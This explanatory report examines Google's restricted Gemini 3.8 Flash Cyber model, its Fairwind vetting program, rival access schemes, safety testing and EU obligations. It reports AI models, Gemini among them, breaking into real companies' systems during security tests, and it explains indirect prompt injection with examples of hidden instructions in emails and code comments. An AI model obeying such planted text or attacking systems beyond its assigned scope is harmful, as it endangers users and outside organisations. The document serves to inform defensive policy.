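Governments, critical infrastructure operators, technology companies and software maintainers can apply to use Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google vets applicants through the Fairwind Program, which it launched on the same day as the model. It restricts access because the model will do security work that ordinary Gemini models may refuse, and some of that work would also help an attacker.

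### Where the "government-only" description came from

The description matches a headline on the technology news site The Next Web, *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments*. The headline omits the testers mentioned in the article, where Constantin (2026) wrote that Google had restricted the model to "trusted testers and governments".

Google's wording made the mistake easy to make. In July, Popa and Flynn offered the previous Cyber model to "governments and trusted partners", and Google used the same phrase for Fairwind in September. The phrase lists governments first, and "trusted partners" could mean almost anyone.

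Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, is more specific. Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, lists three groups that get access first:

- governments and national cyber authorities
- critical infrastructure operators in healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance
- "core technology platforms", whose software protects or exposes millions of other users

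Flynn also says the program includes cybersecurity companies. Other reporters described the arrangement correctly at launch. Help Net Security wrote that Google had reserved the model for "vetted security teams", and SiliconANGLE listed technology firms alongside government agencies and infrastructure operators.

In the model's launch post, Google calls the third group "software maintainers", which doesn't quite mean the same as core technology platforms. A large cloud company is a platform, while a maintainer can be a volunteer who looks after a small piece of code used by thousands of programs. Such a volunteer would struggle to meet Fairwind's rules, which assume an organisation with its own security team.

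Google had more than 650 Fairwind partners worldwide at launch, but not all of them can use 3.8 Flash Cyber. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, only "a set of" partners get the cyber models. Google doesn't say how many.

### How does an organisation get access?

For example, a regional electricity company that wants to check the software controlling its substations would apply for access through its Google Cloud account team. If it isn't a Google Cloud customer, it would need to become one first.

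Google then checks the company's security history and record of ethical conduct. It promises to answer eligible applicants as soon as it can, but sets no deadline. Checking security history makes sense because a company that attackers often break into could lose control of its access to the model. But the check could also count against the companies that most need help.

If Google accepts the electricity company and gives it the model, the company has to follow these rules:

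| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Users | Only internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams |
| Signing in | Each user signs in individually, with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication |
| Records | The company tracks which employees have access and how they use it |
| Purpose | Defence or academic research |
| Sharing | No sharing, redistributing or selling access |

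The sign-in rule requires more than the one-time code that many companies send employees. An attacker can set up a fake sign-in page, collect the code and use it within seconds. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a hardware security key, check the website's address and won't work on the fake page.

Google allows Fairwind partners to use the models for "dual-use" tasks, which can help both defenders and attackers. Its examples are authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis. The electricity company could stage an attack on its own network, work out how a supplier's program behaves without seeing its source code, or take apart a virus to learn how it spreads. It could not attack a competitor's network to check for the same weakness.

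The company's security team can run the model and produce a patch, but the programmers who maintain the substation software can't run it unless they belong to that team. A company that has outsourced all its security has no obvious group of employees who qualify. Its security contractor can't pass on Fairwind access, although the ban on sharing doesn't by itself stop the contractor's own testers from doing authorised work for clients.

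### What can other Google Cloud customers use?

Any Google Cloud customer can run CodeMender with Google's publicly available models. Flynn recommends combining it with Google's AI Threat Defense security products.

The ordinary models have tighter safeguards, which could interfere when CodeMender tries to confirm a flaw. A request for a test that triggers the flaw can look like a request for help with an attack. If the model refuses, the customer has to confirm the suspected flaws some other way.

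Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to everyone, including customers outside Fairwind, 41 days after it launched 3.8 Flash Cyber. Argon scored more than 20 points higher on CWE-Bench, which tests how well models write patches. After that, 3.8 Flash Cyber's main advantages were that it refuses less security work and probably costs less.

### What has changed since September?

Google has since used Fairwind to release newer models. In October, it announced that it would release Gemini 4 Carbon first to "a subset of cyber defenders" and then to more organisations through Fairwind, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon: erst für Cyber-Verteidiger* (2026) ("Gemini 4 Carbon: first for cyber defenders"). Kovacs also reported in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (2026) that only vetted defenders could use it at first. Google opened Carbon to everyone else on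 10 November.

Google has also made a specialised version, "Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber". In November it offered early access to this version and CodeMender in Japan, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*. The offer covers government agencies, financial institutions and critical infrastructure operators.

Japan is the clearest example of a country named in Google's efforts, but the offer concerns the newer model. Constantin described the governments with access to 3.8 Flash Cyber as "unnamed". By late November, Google DeepMind was calling Fairwind's model "Gemini for cyber", without a version number, so Google may give a new member Carbon for Cyber instead of 3.8 Flash Cyber.

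### Why does Google restrict the model?

Google's immediate reason for restricting access is that 3.8 Flash Cyber has "a more permissive set of mitigations for cybersecurity" than the general model, which means it refuses fewer requests.

Google checks who is asking to use Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber because a filter that looks only at the request can't tell a developer testing for a bug from an attacker. In the earlier example of a photo app that fails to check a picture's size, the way to prove the flaw is to make an oversized picture and see whether the app crashes. A developer might do this on a test computer to confirm the bug, while someone else might send the picture to a stranger's phone as an attack. Both could send the model exactly the same request, and a security model that refused everything dangerous would be of little use.

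3.5 Flash Cyber demonstrated the danger in July, when it found serious flaws in Google's own systems and then wrote a completely reliable attack that got past two standard protections, according to Popa and Flynn. Google says it prioritized repair over offensive skills when developing 3.8 Flash Cyber. That may have limited how much the model improved at attacking, but fixing a flaw usually requires much of the same knowledge as exploiting it.

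Google's other reason, according to Flynn, is that early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" to repair their systems before attackers can use similar tools.

How much a window helps depends on its length and on how quickly defenders can work. If the electricity company found 300 flaws and could review and install 20 patches a week, it would need 15 weeks to fix them all. Google kept Argon and Carbon restricted for 13 days each, long enough for the company to fix about 37 flaws. It could fix the most dangerous ones first, which would make even a short window worthwhile. Google set no end date for the restriction on 3.8 Flash Cyber, though Flynn expects to expand access over time.

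Some evidence suggests that defenders have been using their time well. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that AI was enabling people to find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever". Horne said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. At the time, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

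A successful head start would look roughly like that. But Horne was talking about AI in general, and people using public models may have made many of those repairs. Nobody has published a count of flaws that Fairwind members fixed before attackers found them.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide access

OpenAI began with a scheme similar to Google's but has since divided access into more levels. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals for work such as checking patches and analysing malware. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused the least and could help with authorised penetration testing.

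OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. It told most defenders to start with GPT-5.5. For many teams, lacking top-level access therefore mattered less than the name "Cyber" suggests.

By the end of November, OpenAI had replaced those levels with two kinds of approval, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing and research. The table gives the access rules for some of its models, according to OpenAI's help page.

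| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Usually standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
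| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Needs separate approval |

As an exception to the entry for Astra, someone with Blue access can get fewer refusals from Astra if their organisation also has Red approval. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the request itself has to run under Red. OpenAI plans to remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027.

Approval takes effect only after an administrator turns Daybreak on for particular users or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user then also has to switch it on for a request. An approved engineer who asks an everyday programming question therefore still gets the standard safeguards. OpenAI also bans customers from reselling Daybreak or building it into products for outsiders.

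The biggest difference from Fairwind is that individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, though not for Red, which is for businesses. OpenAI also offers selected maintainers of critical open-source projects conditional access to a separate security tool. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of code has a clearer route to access with OpenAI than with Google.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. When it released them in November, Anthropic said that anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's safety system could pass flagged Fable 5.1 requests to a weaker Claude model, so a defender without access to Mythos might get a less capable answer instead of a refusal.

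All three companies give the public strong models that refuse some security work and give vetted users more freedom. Google's arrangement in September was the simplest, with one restricted model and one program. OpenAI's is harder to follow, but it can help a small company with malware analysis without giving it the most permissive model.

### Small organisations and many countries are left out

A rural hospital would probably not qualify for Fairwind, even though it holds sensitive records and can't easily stop work during an attack. It may have no security team, no Google Cloud contract and nobody with time to complete an application. A government unwilling to put sensitive code on an American company's cloud also has no obvious way to get access.

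Google's best reply is that fixing shared software also protects organizations without access to the model. If a maintainer uses the model to fix a flaw in Linux or a web browser, a hospital that runs that software gets the repair in its next update. One such fix can protect far more people than giving the model to one more hospital, which is a good reason to put maintainers of widely used software near the front of the queue for access.

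This doesn't help with software that only one organisation uses. If a contractor wrote the hospital's booking system 15 years ago, no large technology company will repair it. Updates also protect only those who install them. A small hospital could fall behind when, as Horne described, major suppliers fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update.

According to Flynn, Google's charitable arm, Google.org, has also given $36 million to 35 cyber clinics in the United States, which provide free security support to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and local utilities. That is about $29,000 per organisation, which is useful but not enough to replace a security team, and it does not help hospitals in countries such as Kenya or Peru.

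CodeMender with a public model partly solves the problem for organisations that can pay for it and have someone to review the patches. The rural hospital is probably held back more by a lack of staff than by a lack of access to 3.8 Flash Cyber.

### A company decides who gets protection first

Google chooses which governments, hospitals and banks get the model, and voters have no direct say. *Google bawi się w Departament Stanu* (2026) ("Google plays at being the State Department"), a column in the Polish magazine iMagazine, made the broader complaint that countries were handing big technology companies the keys to state infrastructure because they had no alternative.

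Dependence on Google is a reasonable worry. A ministry that relies on Google's model to repair its tax system would be in trouble if Google changed the price, withdrew the model or came under pressure from the American government. Google could also gain commercially, because Fairwind brings important organisations onto Google's cloud.

Flynn describes the tools as running inside the customer's own secure cloud environment, and a developer reviews CodeMender's patches before accepting them. The phrase about keys therefore goes too far if it means that Google can change a ministry's software at will. A ministry can reduce its dependence further by keeping staff who understand the code and testing more than one company's model. OpenAI, for example, also accepts applications from governments.

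If access is limited, somebody has to decide who gets it first. A public authority could set the criteria, hear appeals and include organisations that aren't attractive customers. The Decoder reported that the White House was considering regulating such releases when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber. But a government might favour its own agencies and allies, and an international body would probably take longer to agree on a list than Google takes to release a model. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to run the programs under public rules, with an outside body able to review refusals.

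### Vetting can fail

Security Arsenal, a security company, expects attackers to try to "access, steal, or replicate" the capabilities of restricted models. They could steal an employee's account, bribe someone or apply through a company that looks legitimate.

Any program large enough to protect much of society has to trust many people, which makes some failures likely. In a hypothetical program where 200 organisations each gave the model to 20 people, 4,000 people could use it, and four would break the rules even if 99.9% followed them.

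Fairwind's rules make misuse harder but don't rule it out. The sign-in requirement protects well against stolen passwords. Investigators can use records to find a dishonest employee, but perhaps only after an attack. Google can remove a partner for violating the resale ban, but the ban won't stop someone already willing to break the law.

Background checks look for bad intentions, but some harm is accidental. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations over the summer. The companies that ran or commissioned those tests were about as well informed as anyone could be. An electricity company that runs a permissive model with the wrong network settings could make the same kind of mistake.

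Restricting access can still be useful if some misuse gets through. Google keeps the model's weights private, so it can stop misuse by closing the account. A few misusers among thousands of vetted people would also be easier to investigate than anonymous customers around the world.

### Cheap open models may make the restriction pointless

Anyone, including attackers, can download an open-weight model, run it privately and try to remove its safeguards. If such models become as good as 3.8 Flash Cyber at finding flaws, restricting access to Google's model will do very little to stop attackers, but the application process will still slow down defenders.

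By autumn, attackers were already using cheap models. On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* warned organisations about attacks by AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software built for authorised security tests, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

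The tools are faster and more thorough than human attackers, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run. Artex, the tool the NCSC saw most often, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

This evidence supports two of the objections to Google's policy. Attackers can avoid vetting by using open models, and illegal resellers show that controls on customer accounts can fail. However, the NCSC did not report any misuse of a Fairwind model or identify in its warning which companies' models the resellers supplied.

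Other details make the evidence less damaging to Google's case. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the NCSC found that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The tools helped attackers find forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces faster. Finding a 13-year-old flaw in Chrome, as 3.8 Flash Cyber did, is a very different task. Attackers with cheap models may still be some way from doing that routinely, and restricting access to better models could keep it that way for a while.

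It may not last long, since the cheap MiMo V2.6 Flash had almost matched Argon on Vals AI's CyberBench by early November. On 1 December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models had changed the risks for all organisations.

The case for restricting 3.8 Flash Cyber was therefore stronger in September than it is in December. Google's general models now write better patches, and cheap rivals are close behind them. A short restriction on each new, more permissive model is easier to justify, provided that defenders use the time. Keeping an old model restricted once attackers have equally good alternatives would mainly withhold it from small organisations.

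David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and early access can't solve that problem either. An attacker's agent can fail a thousand times with little consequence, but a defender's agent that installs one bad patch might shut down a hospital's records system. The hospital would still need to test each change if it had a better model.

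For most organisations, joining Fairwind is less urgent than fixing simpler weaknesses. The NCSC said good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The electricity company could remove old access keys, protect its exposed interfaces and install overdue updates while it waits for Google's answer.

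## What did safety testing of the two models cover?

Google ran its full tests for severe risks on Gemini 3.7 Flash and applied the results to 3.8 Flash, because it judged the newer model not materially more capable in the areas tested. It also checked 3.8 Flash for harmful content and resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. For 3.8 Flash Cyber, Google has published a prompt-injection score but apparently no model card or separate safety assessment.

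### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets rules for testing models for severe risks and choosing safeguards. It covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people's beliefs; and a combined area for AI research and misalignment. Misalignment means a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

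The main thresholds are critical capability levels. A model reaches one when its capabilities would raise the risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. Version 3.1 of the framework, from 17 April, added a lower threshold in some areas, the tracked capability level, for significant but not severe harm. Google also sets an alert threshold just below each critical level to flag models that could reach that level before its next full assessment.

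For cyberattacks, Google has a critical level but no tracked one. A model reaches the critical level if its help with high-impact attacks is enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The framework doesn't define "severe" with a number of victims or a sum of money. A model that helped a gang break into a few dozen small businesses might do real damage without reaching any formal cyber level.

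Google can still release a model that reaches a critical level. It first has to write a safety case arguing that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and an internal governance body has to accept the remaining risk. If a model reaches only the alert threshold, Google studies how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, the plan can include moving the alert threshold.

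Google makes these decisions itself and involves outside experts when it sees a need. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, calls the tracked levels an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

### What Google found in 3.7 Flash

Google DeepMind reported these results in the 3.7 Flash model card:

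| Area | Tracked level | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Not reached | Reached | Not reached |
| Cyberattacks | None exists | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | None exists | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI research and misalignment | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

The 3.8 Flash card mentions only that 3.7 Flash reached no tracked or critical level, and omits that 3.7 Flash had reached two alert thresholds.

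In the CBRN tests, experts tried to get the model's help with two weapons scenarios. Some got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google still placed the model below the critical level because average results were modest and the experts had to steer the model to some of the details.

3.7 Flash reached the alert threshold for severe harm but stayed below the tracked level for lesser harm. This is probably because a few worrying test results are enough for an alert, while the tracked level depends on a broader judgment about whether the model adds a material risk of an attack. Google based that judgment on the model's lack of "nuanced expert knowledge" and practical depth.

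The cyber result is much harder to interpret, because the card covers it in one sentence, with no scores and no indication of how far 3.7 Flash was from the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had already reached the alert threshold, according to Google's card for 3.1 Pro, which ConductAtlas quotes. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, so by August 2026 Google had had models between the alert threshold and the critical level for nine months.

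### Do the results carry over to 3.8 Flash?

In the 3.8 Flash card, Google DeepMind says it is "confident" that the model is "unlikely to reach any" tracked or critical level, because 3.7 Flash reached none and 3.8 Flash has no "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" in the areas the framework covers.

The framework allows this shortcut. Google must do a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, Google looks at the new version's origin, size and results on general tests. It may also run shorter versions of its danger tests, but Google doesn't state in the card whether it did so for 3.8 Flash.

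Google had also relied on another model's results in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* used tests of Gemini 3 Pro, a more capable model. That was a safer inference, because a weaker model is unlikely to cross a threshold that a stronger one did not reach. For 3.8 Flash, Google relied on results from a weaker model.

That reasoning works only if 3.7 Flash was far enough below the critical cyber level. Suppose the critical level were 100 and the alert threshold 80. A five-point improvement would leave 3.8 Flash well below the critical level if 3.7 Flash scored 82, but above it if 3.7 Flash scored 97. Google presumably knows roughly where 3.7 Flash stood, but it hasn't published enough for anyone else to repeat the reasoning.

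### Does this fit with Google's claims about cybersecurity?

On the day Google published that card, it also attributed part of 3.8 Flash's improvement to cybersecurity training and called the Cyber model's performance "frontier-level". These statements seem to conflict with the finding that nothing material had changed in the areas the framework covers, which include cyberattacks.

The claims may be compatible because they concern different skills. A model could get much better at finding and patching flaws but improve very little at the other skills an attack requires. A severe attack on a power grid, for example, might also require turning a flaw into a reliable exploit, getting past several layers of defence, staying hidden and understanding the equipment well enough to damage it. Google says it prioritised fixing flaws over exploiting them.

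"Frontier-level" also describes how a model compares with other models, while the critical level concerns harm. A very high score on a test like CyberGym, which measures how well a model reproduces known flaws, doesn't by itself put the model in the most dangerous category. GPT-5.6 Sol scored within three points of the Cyber model on CyberGym, and OpenAI rated Sol below its own top cyber threshold.

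Most of the cyber improvement may instead be in the Cyber model, which the card does not cover. The ordinary 3.8 Flash could then be about as good at security work as 3.7 Flash, as the card implies. But if the shared core produced most of the Cyber model's gains, the ordinary model improved substantially too. Its safeguards don't affect this question, because the framework's levels are about what a model could do without them. The ordinary model's score on Google's 20-language security test would help to answer it, but Google has not published that score.

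Google's conclusion about 3.8 Flash is probably right, mainly because causing severe harm takes much more than finding more bugs. But 3.7 Flash had already set off an alert for cyber, and Google says it trained the next model hard in that area. Those were good reasons to repeat the cyber tests on 3.8 Flash and publish the results, even if the framework didn't require it.

Google also ships 3.8 Flash with safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse, although it considers the model unlikely to have reached any tracked or critical level. It normally applies safeguards before models reach critical levels (Google DeepMind, 2025).

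### Has Google assessed the Cyber model separately?

Google appears not to have published a model card for 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, listed neither that model nor its predecessor, 3.5 Flash Cyber, on 23 November. The index may sometimes be out of date, since it also lacked a card for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had been on general sale for two weeks. But that wouldn't explain the absence of 3.5 Flash Cyber, which came out in July. Google had meanwhile added cards for much less sensitive products, including its speech models.

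Google may have assessed the Cyber model privately. It could also have treated the model as a version of 3.8 Flash, since both have the same core, and relied on the same inference from 3.7 Flash. That inference would be weaker for the Cyber model because Google tuned it for security work and it refuses fewer requests.

Under the framework, Google may also skip a full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to "a small number of trusted testers", if its governance body accepts the remaining risk. This can apply even to a model that has reached a critical level, although Google would then need a safety case. Google could argue that vetting customers through the Fairwind Program makes the release low-risk. It is less clear whether the number of users is small, because Google hasn't said how many of its Fairwind partners can use the model. Google also hasn't said whether it used the exemption.

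An AI governance expert anticipated this gap in 2025, after Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". The expert took this to mean that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions tuned for coding or cybersecurity, and warned that such versions can behave very differently from the original model.

That warning applies to 3.8 Flash Cyber. A useful card would include results for exploiting flaws as well as repairing them, which requests the looser safeguards allow, and whether the model had reached the critical cyber level. Google could publish all of this without revealing attack methods.

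### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

By contrast, OpenAI announced the same week, in its 1 September post on the path to Astra's release, that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical cyber level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Google's framework. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level.

OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

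According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company then encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated it more strictly and monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning. It also required the model to pass an alignment test before staff could use it.

It would be a mistake to conclude from the two ratings alone that Astra is dangerous and 3.8 Flash is safe, because the companies measure different things:

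| | Google's critical cyber level | OpenAI's Critical cyber level |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the model add severe harm by helping attackers? | Can the model carry out advanced attacks by itself? |
| Human involvement | The model may only assist | The model works without human help, or from a general goal |
| Next level down | None for cyber | High, which includes GPT-5.6 Sol |

A model that never acts alone but makes thousands of criminals much more effective could reach Google's critical level without meeting OpenAI's definition. A model rated High by OpenAI might reach no formal cyber level at Google, because Google has no tracked level for cyber. Models reported as "no level reached" can therefore vary widely in ability.

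The difference between the companies is partly one of method. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, acknowledges that cyber thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate. Until developers agree on a common threshold, results on the same tests are a better way to compare models than the labels. On those tests, Astra is far ahead of 3.8 Flash in general agent work, so it may well be the more dangerous model, but the labels are weak evidence for that.

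### Harmful content and unnecessary refusals

Google also tests for more ordinary problems, such as a model helping someone harass another person. Automated tests compare how often the new model and the previous one break Google's content rules. For 3.8 Flash, the card gives these changes in percentage points:

| Test | 3.7 Flash compared with 3.6 | 3.8 Flash compared with 3.7 | Better direction |
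|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | +1.17 | -0.4 | Lower |
| Safety in several languages | -0.48 | +5.4 | Lower |
| Safety with images | No change | 0.0 | Lower |
| Tone | -0.47 | +0.2 | Higher |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.84 | +1.1 | Lower |

The 5.4-point rise in the multilingual test is more than four times the size of any other change in the table. Google describes it as a slight regression. The rise means the automated grader would flag about 54 more replies from 3.8 Flash than from 3.7 Flash for every 1,000 non-English prompts in the test.

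How serious that increase is depends on the starting rate, which Google doesn't give. If the grader had flagged 2% of 3.7 Flash's replies, the new rate would be 7.4%, nearly four times as high. If it had flagged 20%, the new rate would be 25.4%, an increase of about a quarter. The card also doesn't list the languages, so a company that serves customers in Hindi or Portuguese can't tell whether the problem affects those languages.

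Google says its staff reviewed the flagged replies and found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false positives, meaning harmless replies that the grader wrongly flagged, or "not egregious". This is reassuring about the worst material, but a reply that is not egregious may still break the rules. Google does not say how many replies fell into each group. If nearly all of them were false positives, the model may not have become less safe at all.

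False positives alone don't explain why the score got worse, since the same grader assessed 3.7 Flash. The grader would have to wrongly flag the new model's harmless replies more often, perhaps because they are longer or discuss sensitive subjects in more detail. That is possible, but it would need evidence.

Specialists outside the development team also tried to make the model produce harmful content, a method known as red teaming. They found safety "similar or improved" compared with 3.7 Flash, and the model met Google's requirements for child safety. These findings offset the multilingual result only if the specialists worked in the same languages, which is unclear from the card.

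Unjustified refusals rose by 1.1 percentage points on a test of borderline prompts that the model ought to answer, such as a nurse's question about how much of a drug is dangerous. Few users would notice 11 more refusals per 1,000 such prompts, but this was the second rise in three weeks. Together the two rises add up to almost two points since 3.6 Flash, although Google warns that results from different model cards aren't directly comparable.

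A developer who plans to use the model in languages other than English should test it in those languages first and could add a separate filter that checks replies before users see them.

### How well does it resist prompt injection?

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in material the model will read instead of typing it into the conversation. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to read her email and list her bills. One message contains a hidden line, in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads it to forward the user's password reset emails to a stranger. A vulnerable model would obey it.

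The risk grows with the number of tools an agent has and the amount of unfamiliar material it reads. Gemini 3.8 Flash takes extra steps and calls tools repeatedly, so it probably has more chances than most models to encounter a malicious instruction.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often such attacks succeed within a set number of attempts. Zeeb transcribed these results from Google's launch chart:

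| Model | Developer | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Google | 6.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 60.1% |

Prompt injection attacks succeeded 40% less often against 3.8 Flash than against 3.7 Flash, a big improvement for 20 days. 3.8 Flash performed close to Opus 5, which costs several times as much per token, while attacks on Sol succeeded about five times as often. This is the strongest published safety result for 3.8 Flash because an outside company designed the test. A day later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than Sol, so the comparison with OpenAI was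 soon out of date.

The Cyber model's 6.0% matters because security teams use it on code they don't trust. An attacker could hide an instruction in a comment telling the model to ignore the next function, which contains the flaw. The half-point difference from the ordinary model is too small to interpret without knowing how many attacks Gray Swan tried.

A rate of 5.5% is still too high for an agent to work unsupervised with sensitive data. If 5.5% were the success rate for a single attempt and attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 20 different messages would have about a 68% chance that at least one worked. Gray Swan allows multiple attempts per attack, so the chance per message may be much lower, but a real attacker can keep trying for longer than a test does.

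Developers can limit the damage by giving an agent only the access it needs. An agent that can read email but not send it can't forward a password reset, even if an injection succeeds. Asking for the user's approval before each payment, deletion or outgoing message helps for the same reason.

### Gemini's break-ins during security tests

In September, Google confirmed that Gemini was among the models that had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests over the summer. The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that three companies were affected.

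The tests took place before Google released 3.8 Flash, but a company can test a model long before releasing it, so the timing doesn't show which model was tested.

These incidents concern a weakness in safety testing that capability thresholds don't cover. In its misalignment tests, Google DeepMind found that 3.7 Flash could recognise a test environment but could not get around the restrictions. That result is useful if the restrictions work. But if someone leaves an internet connection open, an agent can reach a stranger's server just by continuing to pursue its assigned task, without any skill at evading restrictions.

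A model could therefore stay below every critical level and still cause harm through a tester's mistake. How worrying such a case is depends on what information the model had about whether its target was real. Attacking a real company because all the available information suggests an exercise is a different problem from continuing after finding clear signs that the company is real. Testers can reduce both risks by blocking outside connections, listing the addresses an agent may attack and stopping it automatically if it tries any other.

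### What does the EU AI Act require?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to prepare technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm, must also test for such risks, reduce those they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks, as Constantin noted at the launch of 3.8 Flash.

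The two weeks start when a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, or when the company knows that it will, so the deadline can fall before the launch. The Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Google has not disclosed the number for 3.8 Flash.

Constantin's description of each release as "a compliance event" in Europe is probably too strong for a small update. Under its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission counts later training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle if it builds on the same large initial training run. Google's framework has a similar rule for deciding what counts as a new model. If Google made 3.8 Flash by training 3.7 Flash further, it would mainly have to update its existing documents.

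Selling the Cyber model only to approved customers would not exempt it from the Act, which covers commercial supply in the EU, whether to one ministry or the general public.

### Can safety checks keep up with a release every three weeks?

Some of Google's tests would be hard to repeat that often. For the manipulation test, Google studied how conversations with 3.7 Flash changed people's beliefs and behaviour, which required recruiting participants and analysing the results. The CBRN test needed weapons experts. Repeating these tests after 20 days for a model with the same design and data could take experts' time away from testing a more capable model, so a shorter check for small updates is reasonable.

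Small improvements in a dangerous skill can add up to a large one. If four updates in a row each improved the skill by three points, each might seem immaterial, but the last model would be 12 points ahead of the one Google tested. Google's framework guards against this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment. The content-safety table lacks this safeguard because it compares each model only with the one before it, and Google changes the tests between cards.

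The pace of releases limits outside scrutiny more. Google had not published the full safety report for 3.7 Flash when the model went on sale on 13 August, and two days later Google DeepMind still said it would publish the report "shortly". Outside researchers therefore had at most 18 days to examine the evidence on 3.7 Flash before Google used that evidence to justify releasing 3.8 Flash.

Google could ease this problem without slowing its releases much by repeating the automated cyber and CBRN tests on each new version and publishing the scores on launch day. This would take far less work than a full assessment. Those are the only two areas where 3.7 Flash had reached alert thresholds, so they are where a small gain in capability matters most.
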